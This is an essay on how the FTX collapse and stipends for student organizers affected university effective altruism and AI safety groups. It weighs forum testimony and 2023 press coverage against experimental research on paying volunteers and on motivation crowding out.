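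These surveys could have missed some of the damage. Researchers asked students where they had heard of EA and what it meant, not whether they distrusted it. Bankman-Fried's trial also put FTX back in the news later in 2023.

People already involved in EA reacted more strongly. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* recorded a small fall in satisfaction with the movement, but about half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about its organizations, leaders or norms. AnonymousEAForumAccount drew attention to the 38% who were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis. Such people matter to a student group because they might otherwise lead discussions or bring friends.

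The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024) reports that an EA organizer at Yale said recruitment had become harder. Several people once close to the group would not talk to the reporter because they were distancing themselves from the movement, and those who did talk hesitated to call themselves effective altruists. The group kept the EA name but ended its advanced discussion course in autumn 2023. It had also lost a downtown office overlooking the campus, so members now met in a basement.

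The Yale Herald presents the move to the basement as part of life after Bankman-Fried, but its article is weak evidence of an FTX cut because it does not identify who paid for the office or why the group gave it up. The reporter's friend was already attending weekly meetings in a basement of the same building in the autumn of 2022, and FTX failed only partway through that term. The group may have used both places for a while.

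Harvard's EA group was still doing well in spring 2023. Scott and Wall-Feng reported its president's estimate that 20 to 50 students took part regularly, with dozens more in its introductory courses. They described the Harvard AI Safety Team as separate from the EA group, although many EA members worked with it and EA funders supported it. A student who avoided EA because of FTX could therefore join the AI safety group without the EA label and still benefit from EA funders' money.

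The clearest sign of a shift from EA groups to AI safety groups comes from the Netherlands. The number of people completing introductory EA courses at Dutch universities fell 27%, from about 291 in 2022 to about 212 in 2023. James Herbert gave these figures in replies to Leong's *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (2024), and added that organizers saw far less interest in EA programmes but plenty in AI safety ones.

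FTX is only one possible reason. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, and students were soon hearing about AI everywhere. Some who would have taken an EA course in 2022 may have chosen an AI safety course in 2023 because it interested them more. The Dutch numbers don't distinguish them from students put off by the scandal.

AI safety organizers, such as Mukobi at Stanford, had also begun to separate from EA before FTX collapsed. The scandal gave them another reason to do so.

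The EA name could still cause trouble years later. In May 2026, an organizer at another university wrote in the discussion Leong had started that one of about 200 visitors to their group's stall at a clubs fair had accused it of helping rich people feel good while they did harm. Another club withdrew from a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA. The organizer suspected that FTX was a factor in both incidents, but the visitor had not mentioned it and the other club had not explained its members' concerns.

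## The public argument of 2023: does pay distort motives and beliefs?

The argument about paying organizers reached a national newspaper in July 2023, when the Washington Post published an article by Nitasha Tiku that was mainly about campus AI safety groups. A month later, the outgoing president of Columbia University's EA group wrote that he had received far too much money for running it. His main subject was EA groups, but Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship funded both kinds of group.

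### What the Washington Post reported

Tiku's main example was Stanford AI Alignment, which Gabriel Mukobi had helped start the year before. According to the article, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses. Its student-led seminar counted for course credit, and Mukobi offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction.

Mukobi had set out his plans in *The Tree of Life* for a group that he hoped would bring people into the field far more effectively than Stanford's EA group. He compared a broad range of students to the tree's soil and the most promising of them to its roots, whom the group would "funnel" up the trunk. To protect its reputation, the group would put students first and avoid approaching AI professors who didn't share its concerns.

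Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing people to fight rogue AI. She wrote that the funder paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year. It also offered them $14,500 towards health insurance, and their groups could get a maximum of $100,000 for expenses. She gave no figure for Mukobi's pay.

Her critics mostly objected to the ideas. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's work on AI ethics, said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation. She and others wanted more attention for existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Paul Edwards, who taught Stanford's course on human extinction, complained that online forums had replaced expert review and cut out academics. He thought it would be 20 or 30 years before AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, because too many people were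 still involved in running them.

These objections would apply equally to a club run by volunteers. Nobody in the article described a student whose views had changed because of a stipend.

### Open Philanthropy's reply

*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) invited EA Forum readers to discuss the article, and Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied on 6 July. He accepted the half-billion-dollar figure as the funder's total spending on AI over eight years, if its EA and existential risk work counted as AI work. But he said that under 5% of that, or less than $25 million, had gone to student activities such as groups and courses.

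That share depends on what counts as a student activity. Gertler did not say whether he included the Harvard Square office, which could have taken up much of that sum.

Like Bergal the year before, Gertler explained that $80,000 was a full-time rate. A student who took a year off to organize in an expensive city might get it, but most grants were much smaller. He also gave one American group's $7,500 budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

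The $100,000 for expenses matches the Century Fellowship's allowance, and the insurance money was only for people working full-time. A part-time organizer's stipend was a small fraction of the $194,500 a year that readers would imagine an undergraduate receiving if they added up the article's figures.

Gertler corrected the stated scale of the spending but did not give an average stipend. He also answered Gebru's complaint, arguing that algorithmic bias and more extreme dangers both arise partly because AI systems don't behave as their designers intend. He did not discuss whether the money had influenced students' opinions.

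Other readers disagreed about whether Tiku's article was fair. One found it "within tolerance". Jeff Kaufman thought the facts were meant to be accurate but the tone was unfriendly, and pointed to phrases such as "dorm-room musings".

### A paid organizer says he was overpaid

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, posted on 4 August, Dave Banerjee (2023) announced that he had resigned as president of Columbia's EA group after a year and left the movement. He called his pay "outrageous", without saying how much it was, and said he would not apply for such funding again even if he returned to organizing. He said the money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it made organizers work much longer, since most of those he knew about came from wealthy backgrounds.

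Open Philanthropy was surveying organizers about their funding, and Banerjee wanted the results to determine whether and how much they were paid. If pay had helped somewhat, he would cut it to about $15 an hour, a figure he said was off the cuff. At that rate, an organizer working 300 hours a year would receive $4,500. If pay had made little or no difference, he would abolish it. He also suggested giving stipends only to students who needed the money.

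Another paid organizer replied that funding had at least doubled the time they spent on their club. Organizing had previously felt like a distraction from more important things, and they had felt guilty about it. With a stipend, they kept to deadlines and felt responsible for the project.

The survey results support this organizer. Rose reported in December 2024 that stipends had, on average, raised organizers' motivation, hours and self-reported effectiveness substantially but not enormously. Some could not have organized at all without the money. People who receive a stipend have a reason to say it helps, so the survey may overstate the effect. But Banerjee's experience was evidently not typical, at least in hours worked. The survey does not show whether the extra hours were worth the money.

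### Five days among strangers

Banerjee's most detailed criticism was of retreats. He had taken Columbia's introductory EA course in the spring of his first year, and three months after getting involved he went to San Francisco for an EA conference, which he enjoyed, and then a retreat for longtermist organizers. At the retreat he felt lost because everyone was discussing strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded and said things made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it.

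In Banerjee's account, a retreat puts a student among strangers, where disagreeing with the organizers or speakers feels risky. The other guests speak confidently about subjects the student hasn't studied. Checking their claims would mean studying the arguments and counterarguments alone, but the student has come to meet people, and so ends up trusting the other guests. Anyone who does check the claims at home starts with an unusually high opinion of them, because such clever people believed them. Banerjee wrote that retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system", meaning their usual ability to resist bad arguments.

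On this account, part of his mistake was to treat each guest's agreement as independent evidence. The retreat was for longtermists, so most guests had probably accepted the main arguments before they arrived, and many had probably read the same things. A newcomer learns little more from twenty such people agreeing than from two. A student who doesn't know how the organizers chose the guests can easily miss this.

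Banerjee's new belief did not last. He wrote that it took him several months to "sober up" and that rereading critics of EA helped. That fits his theory, since he changed his mind again once he had time to read. But this is one person's recollection, written after he had become disillusioned and in a tone he admitted was more aggressive than he had intended.

In the discussion of *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, one reader said the description matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly. Another had worked on workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. This person said the staff had deliberately created a similarly intense atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds, but had used it to teach ways of thinking and never to argue for a particular cause, though many of them were convinced that AI was dangerous. Learning that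 student retreats did otherwise made this person less willing to support the way EA recruited at universities.

Jessica McCurdy, who by then led CEA's university groups team, apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's events. She agreed that results varied a lot between retreats, but didn't accept that retreats worked mainly by weakening people's judgement. She argued that most people never set aside time to consider how a big idea might change their lives, and that at a retreat they can meet others who have acted on one. Her own first retreats were intense, and she often felt that she didn't belong, but she was glad she went. It helped that she could return to another community where people argued with her.

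Organizers could act on both views by leaving an afternoon free for reading, inviting a well-informed sceptic, and asking students six months later what they believe. They could do all of this with or without a stipend. Donor money does matter to retreats, because few student clubs could otherwise afford to send a first-year across the country.

The discussion of Banerjee's post mixed complaints about stipends with complaints about persuasion. Critics said pay attracts the wrong people, biases what organizers believe, leads them to hide their doubts, turns friendship into recruitment and repels potential members. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

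### Students who come for the pay

A former Columbia student who had become a donor argued that stipends attract the wrong people, because the further pay rises above what other campus jobs offer, the more leading a club appeals to students who mainly want money. Companies have the same problem, but they can measure performance and dismiss people. A student club can do little of either, so the donor thought large stipends would corrupt it.

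The gap in pay was wide at some colleges. A commenter from Haverford College reported a standard student wage of $9 to $10 an hour. An organizer there could have earned two to four times as much on Open Philanthropy's first pay scale. Banerjee's $15 an hour would have removed most of the difference.

Another commenter pointed out that Columbia's club did not advertise salaried posts. Organizers applied to the funder themselves and went through an interview. A student who only wanted money would first have to join the club, become deeply involved and learn that the fellowship existed. The commenter thought this was possible but unlikely.

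CEA, which still offered some stipends of its own, held back part of the money until the end of the semester so it could check that organizers had met its requirements. This would catch a student who took the money and did nothing, but not one who ran every meeting competently without caring about the subject. Such a student might still be doing useful work.

Nobody in the discussion identified an organizer who had joined for the money. Banerjee became interested because a friend taking the course told him every week what he was learning, and Banerjee later gave up a role he thought paid far too well. The charge is reasonable, since Open Philanthropy had the same worry when it launched the fellowship, but the 2023 testimony only suggests that it is true.

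### What organizers come to believe

One commenter described an effect that could develop slowly, without organizers noticing. Organizers who expect more funding for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general would emphasize AI safety in their work. Emphasizing something they don't quite believe would be uncomfortable, and the easiest way to end the discomfort would be to start believing it. Many paid organizers later take jobs in EA organizations, so their biases could add up. The commenter also argued that funders who pay organizers must already think money affects what people do, so they should consider its other effects. The argument about beliefs resembles Rosenfeld's worry from the year before, but adds a way the work itself could change an organizer's mind.

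Banerjee's story doesn't show pay distorting his motives or beliefs. He became convinced about AI at the retreat and took over the club shortly afterwards, so his pay for leading it cannot have caused the conversion, although subsidized travel may have helped. The reward he reported feeling was social. People approved when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and nobody asked him why, but he had to justify himself once he stopped saying it. A club of volunteers could reward agreement in the same way.

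He also changed his mind despite being paid, apparently while he was still president. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because an organizer whose stipend had made his doubts fade would have had no reason to write such a post.

Some readers had experienced different social pressures in EA. Two remembered experienced members pressing them to defend their concern about AI and not taking them seriously when they defended it badly. Others thought fellow students and group leaders were the ones who let weak reasoning pass. If so, beginners would get the least scrutiny from the people they see most often.

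A group can also come to agree about AI without anybody changing their mind. Banerjee described how the introductory EA course began with effective charities and animal welfare, then moved on to human extinction, longtermism and AI. Students who liked the early weeks but rejected the later ones might conclude that they didn't belong in EA. Those who stayed would choose the next year's activities, making the group more uniform each year. He conceded that he probably overestimated how much discussion leaders influenced people, since those who became heavily involved often had similar views already.

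He was less persuasive about his own discussion group. At the end of the course, he asked its five members what they thought was the most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, and he took this as a sign that something had gone wrong. Readers replied that two out of five is poor evidence of groupthink, and that people don't need a degree in climate science to worry about the climate.

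An organizer from the University of Waterloo recognized none of the problems Banerjee described in the group there. Nobody received a salary, and the group spent its grants on things like food and prizes for an AI governance hackathon. It also ran no introductory course and didn't try to turn students into effective altruists. The comparison therefore can't show whether the group avoided the problems because it didn't pay organizers or because it didn't try to persuade students. A better test would follow similar organizers with and without stipends and record their opinions before the money arrived.

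William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially vulnerable because counting new AI safety researchers is much easier than counting people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. His main proposal was an AI safety movement separate from EA. EA could then remain a place to ask how to do the most good, without AI becoming the expected answer.

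With separate groups, students would at least know what they were joining. Banerjee's complaint was partly that a club claiming to explore every cause steered people towards one, and a club with AI safety in its name doesn't claim to explore them all. But the financial incentive to keep believing in the risk would be more direct, since an AI safety organizer who stopped believing in it would have no broader club to work for. One reader feared that separation would reduce the variety of opinion within each movement. Another, who had come to prioritize AI through EA's own principles, thought that pushing such people out would damage EA.

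### What organizers keep to themselves

A student elsewhere who had helped restart a university EA group gave the most direct testimony about hiding doubts. The student was quite certain that lying about prioritizing AI safety would bring in money from CEA, but refused to lie and eventually left the club. Members who did prioritize AI seemed to get recognition, contacts and funding more easily.

That shows what one organizer believed about the funder. It doesn't show that CEA would have turned down an honest application, because the student never made one. Even so, if organizers widely believe that a funder rewards one opinion, some will pretend to hold it, even if the belief is wrong. Together with the accounts of organizers who had told Rosenfeld they followed the money despite their doubts, this is moderate evidence that some organizers concealed their views, though nobody knows how common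 this was.

McCurdy replied that CEA tried to select for understanding. Her team put several counterarguments to applicants in interviews. When the team declined to support a group, it was usually because the organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. The team told such applicants to read more and apply again. It still accepted some people who didn't know important arguments, as long as they were aware of the gaps.

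This guards against organizers who repeat slogans, and it gives applicants a reason to learn the objections. It is less useful for detecting insincerity, because a well-prepared student can explain an objection and then claim to find it unconvincing. It also covered only the groups that CEA screened, and Open Philanthropy ran the larger fellowship without CEA.

Open Philanthropy had funded Edwards's work at Stanford, and he still told Tiku that he considered climate change a bigger threat than rogue AI. So a recipient could disagree in public. But Edwards was an established scholar who had written books and served on the United Nations climate panel. A 20-year-old whose stipend, friends and likely first job all come from the same movement has more to lose by disagreeing.

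The clearest evidence of concealment concerns the stipends. Rose reported that some organizers were reluctant to discuss their pay with other students because of how it might look. Banerjee was sure that Columbia's student newspaper would attack the club if it found out how much he was paid.

### Friends and recruits

Organizers of a club like this befriend people while hoping they will change careers. Banerjee described two occasions when the second aim took priority. After his five students named their top problems, he encouraged the two who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the other three. He also hosted a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania. He thought people had got on well, but felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced anyone to take EA seriously.

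He also noticed this effect on members, who could feel that a friendship would suffer if they stopped seeming useful to the cause. *Bad omens in current community building* had already argued that student groups' efforts to involve large numbers of new people undermined good reasoning and drove away some of the people EA most needed. Mukobi's funnel shows that an AI safety group could also plan from the start to pick out the most promising students and move them through its stages.

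This testimony supports the claim that recruitment affected friendships, but gives little reason to blame the stipends. Banerjee said he had held his retreat because that was what "all good community builders do", and did not mention a funder's target. Volunteers often recruit just as eagerly for a religion or a political party. At Harvard, Scott and Wall-Feng met a student who took the introductory EA course, "fell in love with the whole concept" and was helping to run it a year later. Enthusiasm like hers would explain a good deal of recruiting even if nobody were paid.

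Pay does change what an organizer ought to tell people. A first-year who goes for coffee with an older student will probably assume the invitation is only friendly. If a donor is paying for the older student's time, the first-year might reasonably want to know. The reluctance in Rose's survey suggests some first-years never found out.

### Students who stay away

The charge that pay puts people off has the most direct support. In the discussion of *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a commenter familiar with British student clubs said learning about the stipends at a freshers' fair would have made them think much less of EA. They would have seen a money-making venture instead of students giving their time to something they cared about. The former Columbia student who worried about mercenary organizers said the pay and a space the club maintained had destroyed the club's credibility. Another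 reader found paying student organizers "kind of insane".

These people felt strongly enough to write down their opinions, and they were answering a post that had already called the pay outrageous. The organizers' survey is better evidence. According to Rose, students on campus often had a mildly to moderately negative view of stipends. The survey recorded organizers' impressions, though, and students who decide not to join a club rarely explain why. It also covered EA and AI safety groups together, so it can't confirm Zabel's guess that people would find pay less odd in an AI safety group.

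Several commenters disputed that paying students was so unusual. The organizer whose hours had doubled said that every "serious" club at their university paid students or hired interns, including environmental groups and some of the larger Christian ones. Others mentioned student union officers in Britain and Australia, though the British officers work full-time, during a year away from their studies or just after graduating. Another commenter compared organizers to university chaplains, who are paid to teach and mentor students. A reader replied that a chaplain often needs a three-year graduate degree and rarely earns more than similarly qualified people, so hardly anybody would take the job for the money.

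Paid organizing did not stop AI safety groups from growing. In *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*, a report for Harvard's student newspaper, Nyandoro described a group that had reached 35 Harvard and MIT students within about a year. Nyandoro linked the group's increased activity to public concern about AI. Without paid organizers, the group might have grown faster, or it might have had nobody with time to run its courses.

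Overzealous organizers can also repel people. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, the written version of a talk at an EA conference in early 2023, warned that such organizers turn away talented students and damage the quality of discussion. A student who dislikes both the pressure and the pay may not know which kept them from coming back.

### Who can afford to organize for free

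The best argument for stipends is fairness. A student whose parents cover the bills can give a club ten hours a week, but one who has to earn money for those bills would need to organize on top of a job or leave the club to richer classmates. The commenter from Haverford said that some colleges expect students to contribute about $2,500 a year towards their costs, which many earn over the summer. At $10 an hour, that takes 250 hours, nearly as many as a part-time organizer works in a year.

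McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at university, and a stipend let her spend that time on her EA group instead. In her last semester she no longer needed the money and turned it down. Organizing can lead to paid work in the field, so a club that relies on volunteers may give wealthier students an advantage that lasts beyond university.

This argument supports paying students who need the money, which was one of Banerjee's own proposals. It doesn't justify paying a wealthy student $40 an hour. McCurdy sympathized but said that need was hard to track, so CEA had given stipends only to organizers who asked for them. The organizer whose hours had doubled preferred the simpler rule of paying anyone who works diligently.

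A commenter on Rose's later announcement suggested that a funder could ask whether a student receives need-based financial aid or is giving up a paid campus job to organize, and could limit the stipend to the university's normal student wage. That would remove most of the attraction for someone who only wanted money and make the payment easier for organizers to explain to classmates.

It would do less to stop students from hiding doubts. A student who relies on a stipend for rent takes a bigger risk by disagreeing with the funder than one who spends it on holidays. A funder could reduce that risk by promising to pay the stipend for the whole year even if the student's opinions change. CEA's practice of holding back part of the stipend until the end of the semester would be hardest on students who need it for rent, since they have the least savings to live on while they wait.

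## What research on paying volunteers shows

Neither side in the 2023 argument could cite an experiment in which a funder randomly chose which organizers to pay. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments with people doing other useful work, such as collecting for charity or visiting the sick. Pay could change who applies for the work, how hard they try, and what other people think of their motives. An experiment can detect one of these effects without providing evidence about the others.

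Motivation crowding out is a fall in people's willingness to do something for its own sake once they are paid for it. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, explain that economists use the term broadly, for any case where a reward or penalty has the opposite of its intended effect while it is in force. In one of their examples, about half of the people asked would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, but only about a quarter would once the offer included compensation. Psychologists more often take the reward away and watch whether people carry on without it. In a campus group, economists would look at how well organizers work while they receive a stipend, and psychologists would look at how keen they are after it stops.

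### What onlookers make of a paid volunteer

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model of how pay could reduce the supply of good deeds even among people who like money. Each person chooses how many hours, *a*, to give to a cause, so as to make this sum as large as possible (with simplified symbols):

(*v* + *m* × *y*) × *a* − *C*(*a*) + *g* × *G* − *s* × *S*

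The first part is the direct benefit, which depends on how much the person cares about contributing (*v*), how much they care about money (*m*) and the pay per hour (*y*). *C*(*a*) is the time and effort the work takes. *G* is how generous onlookers think the person is, *S* is how greedy they think the person is, and *g* and *s* are how much the person cares about each judgment.

Raising *y* makes an hour of work more attractive, but it also changes *G* and *S*. Classmates can see that a student spends ten hours a week on a club, but not why. If nobody is paid, the hours are good evidence that the student cares. Once there is a stipend, some students work those hours for the money, so the hours are weaker evidence of caring and may suggest greed.

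In the simplest version of the model, people differ as much in their love of money as in their concern for the cause, and the two are unrelated. Onlookers then give a person's contribution half as much weight as a sign of caring if it earns one unit of pay as they would if it were unpaid, and a fifth as much if it earns two. If people care enough about their image, each increase in pay within a certain range reduces the total work done. A funder might then have to pay a great deal to get more work done than it would by paying nothing.

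Bénabou and Tirole support this with an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Without pay, 52% of women agreed. When the offer included about $7, 30% did, but the figure rose to 53% when they could give the money to a cancer charity. Men's answers changed much less, from 28% unpaid to 37% paid and 33% with the charity option. The model fits these numbers if we assume that being seen as caring matters more to women than to men, which the experiment did not test.

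Student organizers can often hide their stipends from classmates, who then can't hold the money against them. The blood donors couldn't hide their payment from the researchers. The model therefore implies that organizers have a reason to avoid discussing their pay, as some did, and predicts that they would suddenly lose standing if the news got out. It also suggests that McCurdy's decision to turn down her stipend when she no longer needed it could have improved her reputation if people heard about it.

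The model also implies that volunteers will value a reward less if they believe it uses up money for other things they care about. This is especially relevant to EA groups, where an organizer who explains how cheaply a malaria net can protect a child may well think of the nets their stipend could have bought.

### Bonuses for collecting donations

The best-known experiment on paying volunteers took place on Israel's donation days, when pairs of high-school students collect door to door for a charity. Gneezy and Rustichini (*Pay Enough*, working paper 1998, published 2000) divided the pairs into three groups of 30. All of them heard a talk about the importance of the cause and learned that their results would be made public. The researchers paid one group nothing and promised the second group 1% of what they collected and the third group 10%.

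| Offer to the pair | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 238.67 | 3 of 30 |
| 1% of donations | 153.67 | 9 of 30 |
| 10% of donations | 219.33 | 2 of 30 |

The pairs paid 1% of what they collected brought in 36% less than the unpaid pairs, and their reward averaged about 1.5 shekels per pair. Raising the share to 10% closed most of that gap, but those pairs still collected less than the unpaid pairs. The evidence is not conclusive, because a difference as large as the one between no pay and 1% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The difference nearly disappears if pairs that collected less than 100 shekels are excluded, so many of the students paid 1% seem to have decided that the job wasn't worth doing.

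Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 25 other students to act as employers, who would each receive 5% of what one pair collected. They could choose an unpaid pair, or give up a fifth of their own share to pay a pair 1% of what it collected. Nineteen chose to pay, giving up money for a pair that would probably collect less. People's confidence that pay improves work is therefore poor evidence that it does. Bergal shared that confidence when she launched Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

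Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024), in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, repeated the experiment with 245 pairs and made it clear that the researchers, not the charities, were paying. Pairs paid 1% again collected less than pairs with no incentive. Another group, who got no money but heard more about the importance of the task and received public recognition, did best. Recognition would cost a funder of student groups very little, though it might also make students keener to look committed than to admit doubts.

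These experiments are fairly similar to paying a bonus per recruit, which Open Philanthropy's fellowship did not do. The fellowship paid organizers for an estimated number of hours, regardless of how many students joined. It also paid them far more than a token amount. The Israeli result may be largely explained by people feeling insulted by a tiny reward, which hardly applies here.

### Paying for hours

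Gneezy and Rustichini's other experiment included a fixed payment, which is more like an hourly stipend. They gave 160 university students a 50-question test and paid everybody 60 shekels for turning up. Students with no further reward answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer averaged 23.1, while those offered one or three shekels averaged about 34. Students paid only for their time therefore did better than those who were also offered a small bonus. Every group received the fixed payment, so the experiment can't show how it affected their effort.

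Psychologists have more evidence about payment that does not depend on results. In a typical early experiment, Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle, paid half of them for solving it in a second session, and then left everyone free to play again. The paid students spent less time on the puzzle in the final session than the unpaid ones. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 such studies. Rewarding people simply for working on a task reduced their later willingness to do it in their free time by 0.40 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, the average rewarded person was less willing than about two-thirds of the people who had received nothing. Self-reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 standard deviations.

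This seems to count against stipends, but it conflicts with a summary of the earlier literature by Gneezy and Rustichini, who reported that a fixed payment unrelated to performance did not reduce motivation. The results may differ because some payments were for coming to the laboratory and others were for doing the puzzle there. A stipend for ten hours of organizing a week is more like payment for doing the puzzle. The experiments also usually gave a reward once, for a short task. Organizing lasts for months and includes many tasks that nobody would do for fun, such as booking rooms and chasing people for replies, so students have no enjoyment of those tasks to lose.

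The result matters most when a funder stops paying. An organizer who has thought of the club as a job for two years might drop it when the money ends, even though they would once have done it for free. Payments to landowners for protecting nature raise the same worry. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes the research on it as mixed.

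Another meta-analysis, covering 40 years of research, is more favourable to hourly pay. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, found that intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when rewards depended directly on results, and more when the link was indirect. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. An organizer's stipend depends on results only indirectly, through the chance of renewal. If these findings carry over, a student who cares about AI safety will run a better discussion than one who doesn't, even when both are paid, and a bonus per recruit would probably produce more sign-ups but worse conversations.

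Pay may also have little effect on the quality of work, good or bad. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for researchers' tendency to publish the results they expect. In field experiments, the corrected effect of financial incentives on performance was zero or tiny, and slightly weaker for prosocial work than for ordinary jobs. This counts equally against the claim that stipends ruin organizers' work and Zabel's hope that higher pay would improve it.

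This research does not contradict the organizers who told Open Philanthropy that stipends had raised their hours. Most of the experiments offer extra money, such as a bonus for correct answers, to people who already have time to do the task. A stipend can also free up time by letting a student give up a shift in the dining hall. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes that incentives often succeed, but warns that they may draw people away from other good works. A student who spends 15 paid hours a week on an AI safety club might otherwise have spent some of them tutoring for free.

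### Who answers the advertisement

Two large experiments with rural health workers in Africa tested whether better rewards attract people who care less, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, worked in Uganda with BRAC, a large development organization that was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and painkillers. The job was new to the villages and took about 15 hours a week, much like the work of a busy student organizer. Earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could advertise the same job with different earnings figures. Some villages received leaflets advertising at least 7,000 shillings a month (about $2), others up to 30,000 ($9) and others up to 200,000 ($59).

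*Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, reports that advertising the highest earnings figure attracted three applicants per vacancy, while the lowest attracted two. About 40% of women in the comparison group believed the job put earning money before helping the community, and the highest figure raised this share by 7 percentage points. Women who had volunteered in health before became less likely to apply, and women who never had became more likely. Recruits from villages where low earnings were advertised did better work, including more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, recruits from the high-earnings villages were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

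Some of the women may have quit because they were disappointed by their earnings. A woman who had read "up to 200,000" and then earned a fraction of it had a reason to leave, however much she cared about her neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, interpret Deserranno's figure this way.

Their own experiment was in Zambia, where the government was hiring two health workers for each of 167 communities. In half of the 48 districts, the recruitment poster urged people to serve their community. In the other half, it urged them to boost their careers and listed better jobs they might move up to, such as nurse. Neither poster mentioned a wage. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should have come from who had applied.

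The career poster attracted people with better exam results. These applicants scored slightly lower on a measure of concern for the community, 2.34 against 2.51, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. There was no gap among the best-qualified applicants, and local panels mostly chose from that group. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%.

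Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by noting that able people have other options. An able person who still applies for a modest job in a village probably cares about the village, even if the prospect of promotion also influenced the decision. A less able person with few alternatives may apply whether they care or not. Better rewards therefore do little harm if the employer picks the strongest candidates, but they can lower the average level of concern if it picks at random.

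Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. BRAC's job combined health visits with selling, so a high figure could make women see it mainly as a sales job. The Zambian poster linked ambition to medicine, and recruits from both sets of districts still named service as the main benefit. Recruiters in Zambia also had more candidates to choose from, with 4.7 interviewed for each post compared with two or three candidates in Uganda, and they required candidates to have finished secondary school. The rewards differed too. A large monthly sum appeals to almost anyone, but a chance of becoming a nurse appeals most to someone who could pass the exams.

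On selection, Open Philanthropy's fellowship was more like the Ugandan case. In its first months it evaluated fewer than two candidates for each award, so it could not be very selective. Its programme page also resembled the high-pay leaflet, since it listed full-time rates for students who would mostly work part-time. But the funder looked directly for people who cared about their groups, and most applicants had already shown some interest by joining one, whereas the Ugandan women were hearing about the job for the first time.

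The Zambian result is stronger evidence about career prospects than about stipends. The hope of a later job in AI safety could attract able students to run a campus club even if the post is unpaid. There is some evidence that pay alone can also attract able people. Ashraf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, in which higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were no less public-spirited.

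How prominently a group advertises the money could matter as well as the amount. In *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior*, Yoon and Woolley report a set of experiments, including an appeal to 22,468 university alumni. They found that drawing attention to an incentive worked better on people with little desire to help than on those with a strong one. A club that wants committed organizers would do better to mention the stipend after students show interest, though it would then miss those who rule out organizing because they assume it is unpaid.

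### Does a paid advocate come to believe it?

None of these experiments measured whether pay changed anyone's opinion of the cause. The health workers did not need persuading that malnutrition was bad, but an AI safety organizer spends hours a week presenting a disputed claim about the future. Rosenfeld feared that the money would make that claim seem truer than it is.

The classic experiment on paid advocacy points the other way. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of deliberately tedious tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who hadn't told the lie gave an average rating of −0.45, those paid $20 gave −0.05, and those paid $1 gave +1.35. Festinger's explanation was that people dislike saying things they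 don't believe. In his account, $20 was enough to justify the lie, but students paid $1 could feel better by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

This is a problem for the commenter's 2023 argument that organizers would come to believe in AI risk to escape the discomfort of promoting it insincerely. If Festinger was right, a generous stipend should reduce that discomfort, and an unpaid organizer with doubts would feel more pressure to talk himself out of them. Bénabou and Tirole give another reason to expect this. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their motives partly from their past behaviour. A paid organizer who looks back on a year's work might conclude that he did it because it was his job.

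But the students in Festinger's 1959 experiment told one small lie and kept the money whatever they thought afterwards. An organizer's next stipend, and perhaps a career, may depend on staying convinced, which would give the organizer a continuing reason to avoid doubts.

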